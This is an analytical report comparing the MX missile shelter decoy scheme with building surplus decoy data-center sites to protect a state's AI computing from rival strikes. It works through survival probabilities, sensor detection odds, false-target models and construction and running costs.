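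| System | Soviet warheads assumed | Shelters | Missiles | Acquisition | Life-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 3,000 | 4,600 | 200 | $37.2 billion | $43.5 billion |
| Expanded for 1990 | 7,000 | 8,250 | 360 | $52.9 billion | $62.4 billion |
| Expanded for 1995 | 12,000 | 12,500 | 550 | $71.1 billion | $82.6 billion |

The Air Force's well-known figure of $33.8 billion is easy to misread because it was both the planned system's life-cycle cost in 1978 dollars and, by coincidence, its acquisition cost in 1980 dollars. The acquisition cost is the one to compare with OTA's estimate of $37.2 billion. Neither estimate includes compensation for the effects on the region, which OTA thought could add several billion dollars.

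In the last two rows of the table, going from the 1990 system to the 1995 one adds $18.2 billion in acquisition costs to offset 5,000 more Soviet warheads, or roughly $3.6 million per warhead. The Soviets would have the cost advantage if they could add an accurate warhead for less.

Besides their cost, the shelters would also have taken years to build. The Air Force planned to finish about 100 a month and complete all 4,600 in 1989. At that rate it would have approached 8,250 only in 1992, when that might have been too few. With an extra $400 million at the start for things like cement plants, it could have built 2,000 a year and reached the necessary number in about 1991. The government would have had to decide by 1983, or 1984 at the latest.

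OTA doubted that American intelligence would by then have a reliable estimate of how many warheads the Soviets would have in 1990. Some Soviet leaders might not have decided how many to build. The United States also could not build 4,600 shelters first and add more if they proved too few, unless it was willing to leave the missiles vulnerable until the mid-1990s.

OTA also suggested that the Soviets might respond to the pace of shelter construction. A slow program could tempt them to add warheads to stay ahead, whereas a fast one might convince them that adding warheads was pointless. In the second case, the extra shelters would have proved unnecessary because building them had deterred the Soviet buildup, but the United States would have learned this only after paying for them.

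As an alternative to building more shelters, the Army proposed hiding a small defensive unit, with a radar and nuclear-armed interceptors, in one shelter of each cluster. The unit would shoot down the first warhead heading for the missile's shelter, so the Soviets would have to fire two warheads at every shelter, or 46 per cluster instead of 23. OTA estimated that this would cost an additional $10 billion to $15 billion, compared with $15 billion to $20 billion for expanding the system to meet the 1990 threat.

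However, adding a defensive unit to save money on shelters would have made the hiding problem worse, because the unit would have had to be indistinguishable from both the missile and the decoys. A concrete decoy can take almost any shape, but a radar's function limits its shape, so engineers would probably have had to alter the missile's canister and the decoys to resemble the defensive unit. The unit would also have had to keep operating with nuclear explosions about a mile away, and the United States would have had to amend or leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

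OTA's projections were deliberately cautious, and it acknowledged that the Soviets might have spent the money on protecting their own missiles instead. The uncertainty was a serious weakness because the United States had to choose the size of the system before it knew what the Soviets would do. This is the strongest of the three technical objections because it follows from simple arithmetic and testing the decoys would not have removed it.

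### The Townes panel and the cancellation

According to Medalia (1981), in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, Reagan had criticized the shelter plan during his election campaign, apparently over its cost, complexity, and social and environmental effects. The Air Force and the Armed Services Committees in Congress strongly supported the plan. In March 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger appointed 15 experts from outside the government, led by the physicist Charles Townes, to review the choices again. Sevin writes that the new administration's review arose from concerns about hiding the missiles, predicting the Soviet threat and the effects on the environment.

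In early September, about a month before the decision, the leading option seemed to be a smaller version with 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. On its own, this version would have been almost useless, because the Soviets could have fired two warheads at every shelter. Medalia calculates that about two of the missiles would have survived.

Reagan rejected both versions on October 2. He said such schemes would be "just as vulnerable as the existing Minuteman silos" (Reagan Library transcript, 1981), because however many shelters the United States built, "the Soviets can build more missiles, more quickly, and just as cheaply". When a reporter asked about politics, he cited the Townes panel, which he said had found that the Soviets could destroy everything in the area just by aiming more warheads at it.

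Reagan's stated reason was the growth in Soviet warheads, and his remarks did not mention decoys, signatures or spies. The reason has a sound basis, because if 7,000 warheads left 17 of 200 missiles, about 92 percent would be lost, similar to what Soule and Davison had expected for the silos. But Reagan overstated the case. OTA thought that staying ahead after 1991 might not be difficult if the United States built 2,000 shelters a year, and Reagan gave no figures to support his phrase "just as cheaply".

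Reagan's alternative makes it hard to believe that survival was the only consideration. The government would put the first MX missiles in strengthened existing silos while it studied patrol aircraft, missile defense and deep underground bases, and would choose among them by 1984. *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1981) gives the total as 100 missiles, with the first 36 in Minuteman and Titan silos. When a reporter asked why a missile would be safer in a silo whose location the Soviets presumably already knew, Reagan conceded that stronger silos would help only for a while. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, argued that strengthening the silos would not save them, because the Soviets could place a warhead so close that the silo would be inside the crater.

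General David Jones, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also disagreed with the decision. Three days later, he told a Senate committee that Reagan's strategic program had gone ahead over his objections, according to an AP report in the Emerald, a University of Oregon newspaper (*MX plan to explode in controversy?*, 1981). Weinberger said at the same hearing that the administration would not revive the shelters.

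Another reporter asked Reagan whether he had rejected the plan because it was Carter's, or because of opposition from the Mormon Church and his friend Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada. Reagan said no. Neither his denial nor the fact that opponents in Nevada and Utah got the result they wanted settles the question. Politics most clearly affected the option of adding shelters to keep up with growth in warheads. Medalia reports that critics doubted the country would accept 8,250 or 12,500 shelters when it was already resisting 4,600. Politics might therefore have prevented an expansion that was technically possible.

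Of the four causes, warhead growth was probably the strongest justification for the cancellation, and politics made the obvious response to it unrealistic. Doubts about hiding the missiles had helped bring about the review and made the plan harder to defend, but the public record does not show that these doubts were decisive.

Some later accounts of the plan are more favorable. In a technical history published by a Defense Department information center in 2019, Sevin writes that an evaluation of the shelters "identified no negative features". He appears to mean the department's own 1980 comparison, so this adds no independent support. He also records unresolved questions about whether the removable roof plugs weakened the shelters.

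Townes had recommended deep underground bases and silos packed so closely together that the first explosions would disable the incoming warheads behind them. Neither idea reached a final design. In 1986 the Air Force began putting 50 MX missiles into ordinary Minuteman silos, the kind of shelter that the hiding scheme was supposed to replace. The missiles stayed there until the Air Force removed the last of them in 2005.

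The United States abandoned the scheme before any Soviet sensor faced a finished decoy, so MX does not show whether concealment on this scale would have succeeded or failed. However, the Air Force could not demonstrate in advance that its decoys would work, and even with perfect decoys it would have had to build shelters faster than the Soviet Union could add warheads.

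## How many surplus sites protect how much computing

The MX plan spread 200 missiles over thousands of shelters, but a state's most important AI computing may be in only a few places. The same arithmetic applies, but chance has a much larger effect on the result.

Suppose a state has 25 sites that look alike from outside. Five hold all its computing and 20 are surplus. A rival knows these totals but not which site is which, and it can make 12 strikes. A strike means whatever it takes to destroy one site, whether one heavy missile or a swarm of drones, and every strike succeeds. Without the surplus sites, the rival could destroy all the computing with five strikes.

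### Survival when the rival has to guess

With F filled sites among N sites in all, and W strikes at different sites, the average number of filled sites that survive is

F × (1 − W/N) = 5 × (1 − 12/25) = 2.6

This is the MX rule with perfect weapons. The chance of losing all five takes some counting. There are 53,130 ways to choose five sites out of 25, written C(25, 5). The 12 sites that the rival strikes contain 792 possible sets of five, or C(12, 5). The chance that the five filled sites form one of those sets is 792/53,130, or about 1.5 percent. More generally, the chance that the rival hits exactly i filled sites is

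C(12, i) × C(13, 5 − i) / C(25, 5)

where 13 is the number of sites it leaves alone.

| Filled sites that survive | Chance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 16.1% |
| 3 | 35.5% |
| 2 | 32.3% |
| 1 | 12.1% |
| 0 | 1.5% |

The average of 2.6 is therefore a poor forecast. About one time in seven, the state keeps one filled site or none. Chance would have mattered much less for MX, because good and bad luck largely cancel out over 200 missiles but not over five data centers. Against 3,000 warheads, the planned MX system would have kept 89 missiles on average. If each missile's fate was independent of the others, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) was about seven missiles, or 8 percent of the average. For the five data centers, it is about one site, or 40 percent of the average.

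Changing the number of surplus sites, while keeping five filled sites and 12 strikes, gives these results:

| Sites in all | Surplus sites | Average surviving filled sites | Chance of losing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| 15 | 10 | 1.0 | 26% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.0 | 5.1% |
| 25 | 20 | 2.6 | 1.5% |
| 30 | 25 | 3.0 | 0.6% |
| 40 | 35 | 3.5 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 45 | 3.8 | 0.04% |

The first seven surplus sites protect nothing, because the rival can still hit every site. A half-built MX system would have had the same problem. After that, the benefit grows quickly at first, then more slowly. Going from 15 total sites to 20 saves one more filled site on average, while going from 40 to 50 saves about a third of one. A state that only wants to avoid losing everything could reasonably stop at 25 or 30 sites. Keeping four of the five filled sites on average would take 60.

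The rival can also buy more weapons. If it doubles its strikes from 12 to 24, the state must double its sites from 25 to 50 to keep the same 2.6. Whether the state can keep up depends on how much a surplus site costs compared with a strike.

Interceptors would help, as OTA found for MX. If a battery at each filled site reliably stopped the first strike, the rival would need two strikes per site. Its 12 strikes would then cover only six sites, and an average of 3.8 filled sites would survive. But placing batteries only at filled sites would reveal which sites were filled, so the state would need batteries at all 25 sites or convincing imitations at the 20 empty ones.

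### When the concealment leaks

If the rival has a sensor that flags 90 percent of filled sites (its detection rate) and mistakenly flags 10 percent of surplus sites (its false-alarm rate), it flags an average of 4.5 filled sites and 2 surplus ones. This narrows the 25 possible targets to about 6.5 likely ones. After striking those, the rival has about 5.5 strikes left for the unflagged sites, which include an average of 0.5 filled sites.

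Averaged over the possible sensor readings, about 0.34 of a filled site survives instead of 2.6. The chance of losing all five filled sites rises from 1.5 percent to about 70 percent. The 20 surplus sites now give slightly less protection than eight that were indistinguishable from filled ones would.

A sensor much less accurate than this could still help the attacker. One that flags 60 percent of filled sites and 30 percent of surplus ones would mark nine sites on average, six of them wrongly, but it would cut the average number of filled sites that survive from 2.6 to about 1.6.

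The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a sensor reading should change the rival's odds that a site is filled. For a flag, it is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.9/0.1 = 9. Before the rival uses the sensor, the odds for any given site are 5 to 20, or 1 to 4. A flag multiplies those odds by nine, to 9 to 4, a probability of 69 percent. When the sensor does not flag a site, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, and the odds fall to 1 to 36, a probability under 3 percent.

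A high detection rate is therefore not enough to identify the filled sites. A sensor that flagged 90 percent of filled sites and 90 percent of surplus ones would have a ratio of one and would not help the rival tell them apart. The state can defend itself by making filled sites look quieter or surplus sites look busier.

If two signatures are independent, meaning that a mistake about one does not make a mistake about the other more likely, their likelihood ratios multiply. A second sensor as good as the first, reading an independent signature, would raise the combined ratio to 81 for a site that both flag. The odds that such a site is filled become 81 to 4, or 95 percent, and the chance of losing all five filled sites also rises to roughly 95 percent. Three independent signatures with a ratio of only two each give a combined ratio of eight when all three point to the same site, which is almost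 as high as the ratio from the one good sensor.

Real signatures often overlap. A dummy load that fools a power meter also gives off heat, so it will tend to fool a thermal camera. Suppose the second sensor still flags 90 percent of filled sites, but also flags half of the surplus sites that fooled the first one. Its flag then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the combined ratio is about 16 instead of 81. If the second sensor always agreed with the first, it would add no information.

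If the state builds all 20 surplus sites to one design, a flaw in that design may also expose all of them together. Suppose the rival has a 50 percent chance of recognizing any given surplus site and never mistakes a filled site for a surplus one. If it recognizes each surplus site independently, an average of 0.95 filled sites survive, and the chance of losing all five is about 37 percent. If it recognizes either all the surplus sites or none, the average rises to 1.3, but the chance of losing all five rises to about 51 percent. That higher chance is another reason to vary the buildings, besides the one OTA gave for varying the MX decoys.

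### Formal models of false targets

Some reliability engineers, who study how systems fail, have worked on decoys, which they call false targets. Gregory Levitin and Kjell Hausken published much of the early work. In *False targets efficiency in defense strategy* (2009), they consider a defender that divides its resources between protecting a single object and deploying false targets that the attacker cannot tell from the real one. The attacker then decides how many targets to attack. Both sides are fully rational and otherwise have complete information. Levitin and Hausken solve this as a game and find the best number of false targets for the defender and the best number of attacks for the attacker.

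The defender of a system with several parts can also build more real elements than it needs. In another paper from the same year, *Redundancy vs. Protection vs. False Targets for Systems Under Attack*, Levitin and Hausken compare such spares with protection and false targets for a system whose combined output must meet a set demand.

Xiao and Peng (2018), in *Trade-Off Between Redundancy, Protection, and Imperfect False Targets in Defending Parallel Systems*, study the same three options with decoys that the attacker may recognize. Their model works like this:

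1. The defender spends a fixed budget on real elements, false targets and protection.
2. The attacker recognizes each false target independently with probability d and ignores those it recognizes.
3. It chooses how many of the remaining targets to attack and divides its effort evenly among them. It cannot tell these targets apart, so the number of real ones it hits follows the same counting formula as in the 25-site example.
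4. An attack with effort T on an element with protection t succeeds with probability T^m / (T^m + t^m).

The exponent m determines how much an advantage in effort affects the chance of destruction. Equal efforts always give a 50 percent chance, and an attack always destroys an unprotected element. If the attacker puts twice as much effort into an element as the defender, the chance is 67 percent when m is 1 and 98 percent when m is 6.

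In Xiao and Peng's numerical example, each side has a budget of 1. A real element costs 0.1, a false target costs 0.03, and the system needs four working elements. Those four would cost 0.4, and the remaining 0.6 could buy 20 false targets if the defender spent nothing on protection. When the attacker rarely recognizes false targets, the defender gains more from buying them than from buying spare real elements. As recognition becomes more likely, the defender does best with fewer false targets and more real elements, but the expected damage still grows.

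They also find that a defender facing a richer attacker should buy more false targets and fewer spares, because the attacker will probably destroy whatever real elements it hits. A defender richer than the attacker should generally do the reverse. When false targets cost more, the defender buys fewer of them and more real elements.

These results broadly support surplus sites against a strong attacker, but only if the sites are cheap and hard to recognize. In the example, a false target costs 30 percent as much as a real element, and a surplus site with its own substation and cooling plant may not be that cheap. Xiao and Peng also assume the attacker can divide its effort as finely as it likes, which fits missiles poorly because a missile can't be divided. They chose their numbers for illustration, so the direction of each effect is more useful than the exact best mix.

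Other papers vary the attacker's ability to tell real targets from false ones. *Defending simple series and parallel systems with imperfect false targets* (Peng, Levitin and colleagues, 2010) provides curves for deciding whether false targets are worth deploying, given their cost and the chance of detection. In *Defending a single object against an attacker trying to detect a subset of false targets* (Peng, Zhai and Levitin, 2016), the attacker can raise that chance by spending part of its budget on intelligence, and the defender can lower it by spending part of its own on disinformation. In *Double intelligence contests vs. Impact contest in defending genuine object*, the attacker may detect the real object as well as the false ones. This model is the closest of these to the data-center case, where a sensor can both miss a filled site and flag an empty one.

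An attacker can also clear away decoys without recognizing them. Levitin and Hausken (2011), in *Is it wise to protect false targets?*, assume that decoys take much less effort to destroy than real targets. The attacker can make a light first attack to destroy as many decoys as possible, then use its remaining resources on the targets still standing. They show that this double attack often beats a single one. Protecting the decoys can defeat the double attack, but mainly when there are few decoys and m is low. Their later paper, *Is it wise to leave some false targets unprotected?* (2013), lets the defender protect only some of the decoys.

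The double attack makes it risky to harden only the filled data-center sites. If cheap drones could wreck ten ordinary surplus buildings but not a hardened data center, the rival could cut the 25 sites to 15 before using any of its 12 main strikes. On average, one filled site would then survive instead of 2.6. If the surplus buildings were as tough as the filled ones, the rival would gain much less from a light first attack.

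### What the attacker has to destroy

Surviving sites are useful only if the state can still use them after losing the others. Peng and colleagues distinguish parallel systems, in which the surviving elements keep working, from series systems, which fail if any element fails. In the 25-site example, if one filled site is enough to continue the AI project, the attack has a 1.5 percent chance of stopping it. If the project needs three filled sites, the chance is 46 percent. If one training run needs all five filled sites at once, the chance is 98 percent, and the surplus sites provide almost no protection.

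The effect of an attack also depends on how long it stops a project. A published simulation of attacks on American and Chinese computing, built to test MAIM, estimates this delay. It sets the amount of effective computing that a state needs to reach a given level of AI, such as superintelligence. Effective computing counts both chips and better methods, so a method that halves the computation needed for a task counts the same as doubling the chips. The simulation projects each country's supply of chips and assumes that more computing speeds up the discovery of better methods. It then removes some of the chips and calculates how much later the country would reach that level of AI.

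The results are discouraging for an attacker:

- Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of a country's existing computing causes little delay, because each year's new chips add more computing than the year before.
- Destroying the chip factories instead gives a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but this works best early on, before the defender has installed the chips it needs.
- Hitting data centers and factories together mainly makes the delay hold up better when the attack comes late.
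- Continuing to destroy 90 percent of new computing every month works best of all, but commits the attacker to a long war.

None of these attacks delays superintelligence by more than three years if it comes in the last year before the defender would have reached it. The defender can also recover by concentrating its remaining computing. If the leading company in the simulation gets 90 percent of the country's surviving computing and uses it all for AI research, the combined attack on data centers and factories loses nearly all its effect. An attack on the factories alone can even leave that company with more computing than it would otherwise have had.

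A blind attack on the 25 sites would destroy 48 percent of the state's computing on average, just below the range of losses that made little difference in the simulation. If the simulation is right, the case for both surplus sites and attacks is weaker, because a state that can replace its losses quickly has less need to prevent them.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The simulation assumes that the defender keeps building at the planned rate, but private investors and insurers might well abandon data centers after an attack, and the government might not replace their money. It also assumes that AI research speeds itself up. If better methods arrive more slowly than expected, chips matter more and losing them causes a longer delay. Even a year's delay could be decisive for a rival that wants to overtake the defender and does not need to stop it permanently.

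The simulation measures attacks by the share of computing destroyed. It does not model the search for the right buildings or the strikes wasted on the wrong ones. It suggests that a serious attack would involve several dozen targets, counting both computing clusters and the supply chain, and that China would have many more targets to destroy in the United States than the United States would have in China. Surplus sites in either country would add to the number of targets there.

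Other writers doubt the threat for different reasons. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, questions whether sabotage can deny a rival progress at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that the leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to imagine either going to war over a seemingly harmless activity. It adds that they might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly. A defender would also have the least time to rebuild at that point.

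Surplus sites could shorten the rebuilding. The 12 strikes destroy 9.6 surplus sites on average and leave 10.4, each with working power and cooling. If the state had spare chips, or could take them from ordinary commercial data centers, it could install them in the surviving sites instead of waiting for new buildings. This benefit does not depend on fooling the rival before the attack, although the rival could strike again once deliveries started.

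### A few large campuses or many medium sites

The 25-site example assumes that the state can divide its computing into five parts, but many large AI projects put as many chips as possible in one place.

The state could instead build five campuses, each five times as large as one of the 25 medium sites, and fill only one. The total computing and spare capacity would be the same. But if a single strike can disable a campus, perhaps by destroying its main substation, the rival can hit all five campuses with five of its 12 strikes. The four empty campuses would then protect nothing, whereas the 20 surplus medium sites would save more than half the computing on average.

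A large campus may be harder to destroy because it has many buildings spread over a wide area. If destroying one takes five strikes, the rival's 12 strikes destroy two whole campuses and two-fifths of a third. On average 52 percent of the computing survives, the same as with the medium sites, but the chance of losing all of it is much higher. The rival has a 40 percent chance of picking the filled campus as one of the two it destroys completely, compared with a 1.5 percent chance of destroying all five filled medium sites. With the 90 percent sensor, the chance of losing everything would be about 92 percent for the campuses and 70 percent for the medium sites.

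More empty campuses would help, but each would have to imitate an enormous data center. A state with medium-sized sites can add decoys in smaller steps and stop when it has enough. It may also have ordinary commercial data centers of similar size, which a rival would have to rule out. The UAE's reported plan to replace one five-gigawatt campus with a network around the country would therefore make surplus sites more useful there.

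Dividing computing among sites helps only if the smaller parts are useful. China launched its National Unified Computing Power Network in 2022 to pool computing across the country. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the target for 2025 was more than 300 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), with 60 percent in designated hub areas. Pooling suits work that splits into separate jobs, such as answering users' questions or running many small experiments. A single large training run is harder to split. A state that cannot train its most important model across several medium sites has to train it on one campus, where surplus sites give the least protection.

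## What a convincing surplus site costs

Computers account for roughly two-thirds of the cost of an AI data center. The building, power and cooling make up the other third, and a convincing surplus site needs nearly all of that infrastructure. A state could build a cheaper decoy by leaving out the cooling plant or the grid connection, but it would look less like a data center in use.

### The split between computers and everything else

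Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the research institute's database of large data centers, puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power that reaches the computers. Servers and networking account for $26 billion, and the building, its electrical and cooling equipment, land and utility works account for the other $12 billion. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site filled with computers would cost about $3.8 billion, and the same site without them about $1.2 billion, or 32 percent as much.

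The property company JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* (2026) implies almost the same split. It forecasts that building a data center in 2026 will cost an average of $11.3 million per megawatt, and equipping it for AI up to $25 million more. At the full $25 million, the building accounts for 31 percent of the total. The brokerage Bernstein's estimate is higher, at 42 percent. According to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Bernstein prices a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips at $5.9 million, including $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Nvidia estimates a total of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, compared with Bernstein's $35 billion, perhaps because Nvidia is assuming more expensive future chips. If chips become more expensive and buildings do not, the share spent on buildings and other infrastructure will fall.

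For now, buildings are becoming more expensive too. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf leads the world on data center construction costs* (2026) gives the latest North American average from the consultancy Turner & Townsend's annual survey of construction costs as $12.06 per watt, plus about 10 percent for an AI facility in the United States. At that rate, 100 megawatts would cost $1.33 billion before land and utility works. UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026* (2026) takes its headline figure from the same survey. With the new building cost and Epoch's figure for computers, the share is 34 percent.

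A third is therefore a reasonable working figure, and 42 percent a pessimistic one. Xiao and Peng's illustrative price for a false target, 30 percent of the price of a real element, is about right for a data center.

Construction costs vary widely by location. In the 2026 survey, they range from $5.79 per watt in Shanghai, the cheapest of 62 markets, to $18.28 in Tokyo, the most expensive, according to The Standard's *Asia emerges as data center hotspot, Japan ranks priciest for construction* (2026). The UAE is fifth-cheapest at $9.20, although EnterpriseAM notes that the Gulf figures are for air-cooled buildings, not the liquid-cooled ones that AI needs. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds a similar gap: a 400-megawatt building costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. If Chinese operators paid as much per megawatt for computers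 as American ones, the building would account for only about 19 percent of the total cost in China. They may well pay a different price, because export controls leave them with less efficient chips.

### Four grades of decoy

The building itself accounts for little of the construction cost. For liquid-cooled data centers in the United States, Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* attributes 9 percent of the cost to the structure and its finishes, 33 percent to mechanical equipment (largely cooling), 48 percent to electrical equipment and 10 percent to the contractor's overheads. The index excludes land and utility works, according to Turner & Townsend's *Methodology*, so applying these percentages to Epoch's $1.2 billion figure gives only approximate prices for a 100-megawatt decoy.

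A bare building would cost about $120 million, including its share of overheads. It would have no substation or outdoor cooling units, so a good satellite photograph could expose it.

A building with a grid connection also needs a substation. Bernstein attributes about 5 percent of total spending to transformers, or $175 million for a site of this size, which would bring the decoy to around $300 million. This estimate is loose because Bernstein's figure probably includes transformers elsewhere on the site, and the cost of a power line depends on its length.

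Full power and cooling raise the price to about $1.2 billion. This is the cheapest grade that counts as a surplus site in this report, because its equipment works and the owner could install chips later.

The most complete grade also consumes electricity, using either a dummy load or obsolete chips. A dummy load could be little more than banks of electric heaters, which should be cheap compared with chips. Obsolete chips would be more convincing and could do some useful computing, although a site with working AI chips is, strictly speaking, a filled site of lower value.

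It is difficult to get enough old chips to fill the surplus sites. Epoch AI finds that the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time, so 100 megawatts of old chips once cost about as much as 100 megawatts of new ones. Old chips are a cheap way to fill surplus sites only for a state that already owns them and has used them for most of their useful life. If that state's computing has been growing quickly, it will own fewer megawatts of old chips than of new ones, and could not fill four surplus sites for every site with new chips.

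To compare the grades, let C be the cost of a filled site, s the share of that cost that a decoy requires, and k the number of decoys per filled site. The total for each filled site and its decoys is

C + k × sC = C(1 + ks)

If s is 0.3, four decoys per filled site multiply the cost by 2.2, and the MX ratio of 22 multiplies it by 7.6. The estimated prices give these multipliers:

| Grade of decoy, 100 megawatts | Approximate cost | Share of a filled site (s) | Multiplier, k = 4 | Multiplier, k = 22 |
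|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare building | $120 million | 3% | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Building with grid connection | $300 million | 8% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Full power and cooling | $1.2 billion | 32% | 2.3 | 7.9 |
| The same with a dummy load | Slightly over $1.2 billion, plus electricity | Slightly over 32% | Slightly over 2.3 | Slightly over 7.9 |

With Bernstein's share of 42 percent, the multipliers for full power and cooling rise to 2.7 and 10.3.

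### Surplus sites or more filled ones

If the state in the earlier example builds every site for 100 megawatts, its five filled sites cost $19 billion and its 20 surplus sites cost $24 billion, for a total of $43 billion. After 12 strikes, an average of 2.6 filled sites survive.

The state could instead spend the same $43 billion on 11 filled sites, but 12 strikes would destroy them all, so the surplus sites are the better protection at this budget. For $57 billion, about a third more, the state could build 15 filled sites. Three would survive the 12 strikes without any need for secrecy, and the state would have three times as much computing until an attack came. That looks like the better purchase, provided the state can get the chips and has a use for them.

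Surplus sites become more attractive as the threat grows. For each strike the rival adds, the state needs about two more surplus sites, for a total of $2.5 billion, to keep the same average number of survivors. Adding one filled site instead would cost $3.8 billion. Either sum is probably far more than the rival would pay for the strike.

### Electricity, staff and the cost of capital

A 100-megawatt dummy load that runs all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours (100 megawatts × 8,760 hours). At an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour, this costs about $44 million. Many data centers would pay more. The cost would be $73 million at the $83.40 price in Epoch AI's model of a typical American site, and $131 million at Bernstein's $150.

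The load could imitate a real site without running at full power all the time. In its model, Epoch assumes that the computers in a filled site average 71 percent of their maximum power, and that cooling and other equipment add 14 percent to what the computers use. A surplus site with the same average would draw about 81 megawatts, including cooling, and its electricity would cost $59 million a year at Epoch's price.

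By OTA's figures, the 4,400 MX decoy shelters together would have needed at most 88 megawatts, less than one 100-megawatt dummy load. Twenty such loads would draw 2,000 megawatts and use 17.5 terawatt-hours a year, about 10 percent of the electricity the UAE used in 2025. Even at the low price of $50 per megawatt-hour, that would cost $876 million a year.

A surplus site also needs guards, technicians and maintenance, since a data center without staff would look odd. KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) puts the running costs of a 30-megawatt cloud site, without electricity, at $7.1 million a year in Spain and $10.6 million in Britain. Labor is the largest item, and filling one post around the clock takes about four employees. Scaling these figures in proportion to capacity gives $24 million to $35 million a year for 100 megawatts, which is probably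 too high because running costs grow more slowly than the site does. One of KPMG's interviewees thought the same staff could run from 30 to 80 megawatts, but that 100 megawatts was "a different ballgame". Bernstein calls labor costs negligible and suggests eight to ten people for a 20-gigawatt complex, which is hard to believe for a site that needs guards day and night.

The largest annual cost is the capital invested in the site. Epoch AI converts construction costs into a yearly charge of 13 percent, which covers the facility's limited life and the return investors require. For a $1.2 billion surplus site, the charge is $156 million. Electricity and staff bring the total to between $220 million and $250 million a year.

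Epoch estimates that a filled site of the same size costs $850 million a year, so the surplus site costs 26 to 29 percent as much. This is slightly below its 32 percent share of the construction cost, because computers wear out or become obsolete sooner than buildings do. Epoch counts 24 percent of the servers' price as a cost each year. Over many years, four surplus sites per filled one would therefore multiply the cost by about 2.1 instead of 2.3.

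### Power that feeds no chips

These prices assume that the state can buy as much power and equipment as it wants, which it often cannot. JLL reports that the average wait for a grid connection in the main data-center markets exceeds four years. Turner & Townsend's worldwide survey of industry professionals gives shorter waits. According to UA.News, more than half of respondents said a connection typically takes one to two years, and nearly a third said longer. In the same survey, 56 percent called access to electricity a significant obstacle, and only just over a quarter thought they had enough contractors for the work already planned.

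On-site power stations can shorten the wait, but many data-center companies want them too. JLL describes surging orders for gas turbines, and Bernstein calls utility-scale power a key bottleneck even as manufacturers such as Siemens Energy and GE Vernova increase production. Equipping a surplus site could therefore leave fewer turbines and large transformers for filled sites.

The size of the sites also affects whether a country has enough power for them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts would be about 25 percent of generating capacity in Japan, 50 percent in France and 90 percent in the United Kingdom. Twenty surplus sites of 100 megawatts each, totaling two gigawatts, would therefore take about 2 percent of capacity in Japan, 3 percent in France and 6 percent in the United Kingdom. If each surplus site had to imitate a one-gigawatt campus,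 these shares would be ten times as high, reaching about 60 percent in the United Kingdom.

When power is the limit, a state that reserves power for surplus sites gives up the computing that power could have run. The 25-site example needs connections for 2.5 gigawatts but runs only 0.5 gigawatts of computers, so the state gives up four-fifths of its potential computing. At the MX ratio it would give up 96 percent. If it filled all 25 sites with computers instead, 12 strikes would leave 13 working sites, five times as many as would survive under the surplus scheme. Switching off the dummy loads would free electricity for other customers but not the connections or equipment, and it would make the empty sites easier to recognize.

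Surplus sites therefore make the most sense for a state that has spare power and builders but cannot get enough chips. China seems closer to this position than the United States. Export controls limit the chips it can buy, its construction costs are low, and Epoch AI expects it to meet AI's demand for power more easily than most countries. A powered building without computers is a much greater waste in the United States, where companies can buy the best chips and compete for grid connections.

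### Later uses for a spare shell

A state recovers part of the cost of a surplus site if it eventually fills the site with chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the large sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. A state with finished sites could skip most of that wait when new chips arrived. If it would have built the site three years later anyway, building it early costs three annual charges of $156 million, or about $470 million, plus running costs.

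Each surplus site stops being a decoy when the state fills it, so the state has to keep building more. The number of decoys it can get this way depends on how quickly its computing grows. JLL expects the world's data-center capacity to double between 2025 and 2030, and AI's share of the workload to rise from a quarter to a half. If AI capacity follows the workload, it will quadruple in five years, growing about 32 percent a year. A state whose computing grew at that rate would need 2.3 times its present capacity in three years. If it built everything three years early, it would have 1.3 surplus sites for each filled one. To have four for each, it would have to build nearly six years early.

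A surplus shell built six years early might not suit the chips in use by the time it is needed. Bernstein expects racks to move to 800-volt power designs by 2027, and the power equipment inside each rack to increase seven- or eightfold. The state that built the shell might have to replace much of the electrical and cooling plant, which accounts for most of the cost.

After an attack, spare sites could also house chips salvaged from damaged ones. A strike, or even a near miss like the one in Bahrain, may cut a data center's power or wreck its cooling while leaving many of the computers intact. At Epoch's rate of 24 percent a year, $2.6 billion of idle servers and networking would lose about $620 million of value annually. Moving the intact computers to a working site within weeks would avoid most of that loss. Spare sites would not help with computers destroyed in the strike, and computers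 make up two-thirds of what the state paid for the site.

A state might also recover some of the cost by renting surplus halls to ordinary cloud companies. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) puts occupancy worldwide at 97 percent, so there should be demand for the space. The tenants' servers would do useful work while replacing some of the dummy load. But few companies would knowingly work in a building that the state wanted an enemy to mistake for a military target.

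### Empty buildings without a plan to deceive

Some data centers stand unfinished or empty for ordinary commercial reasons, which could give a state an innocent explanation for its surplus sites. For example, work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin paused in January 2025. Epoch AI took the pause as a sign of delay and gives no cause, but in November 2025 it still expected Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027. During the pause, anyone watching by satellite would have seen idle construction on part of a very large AI project.

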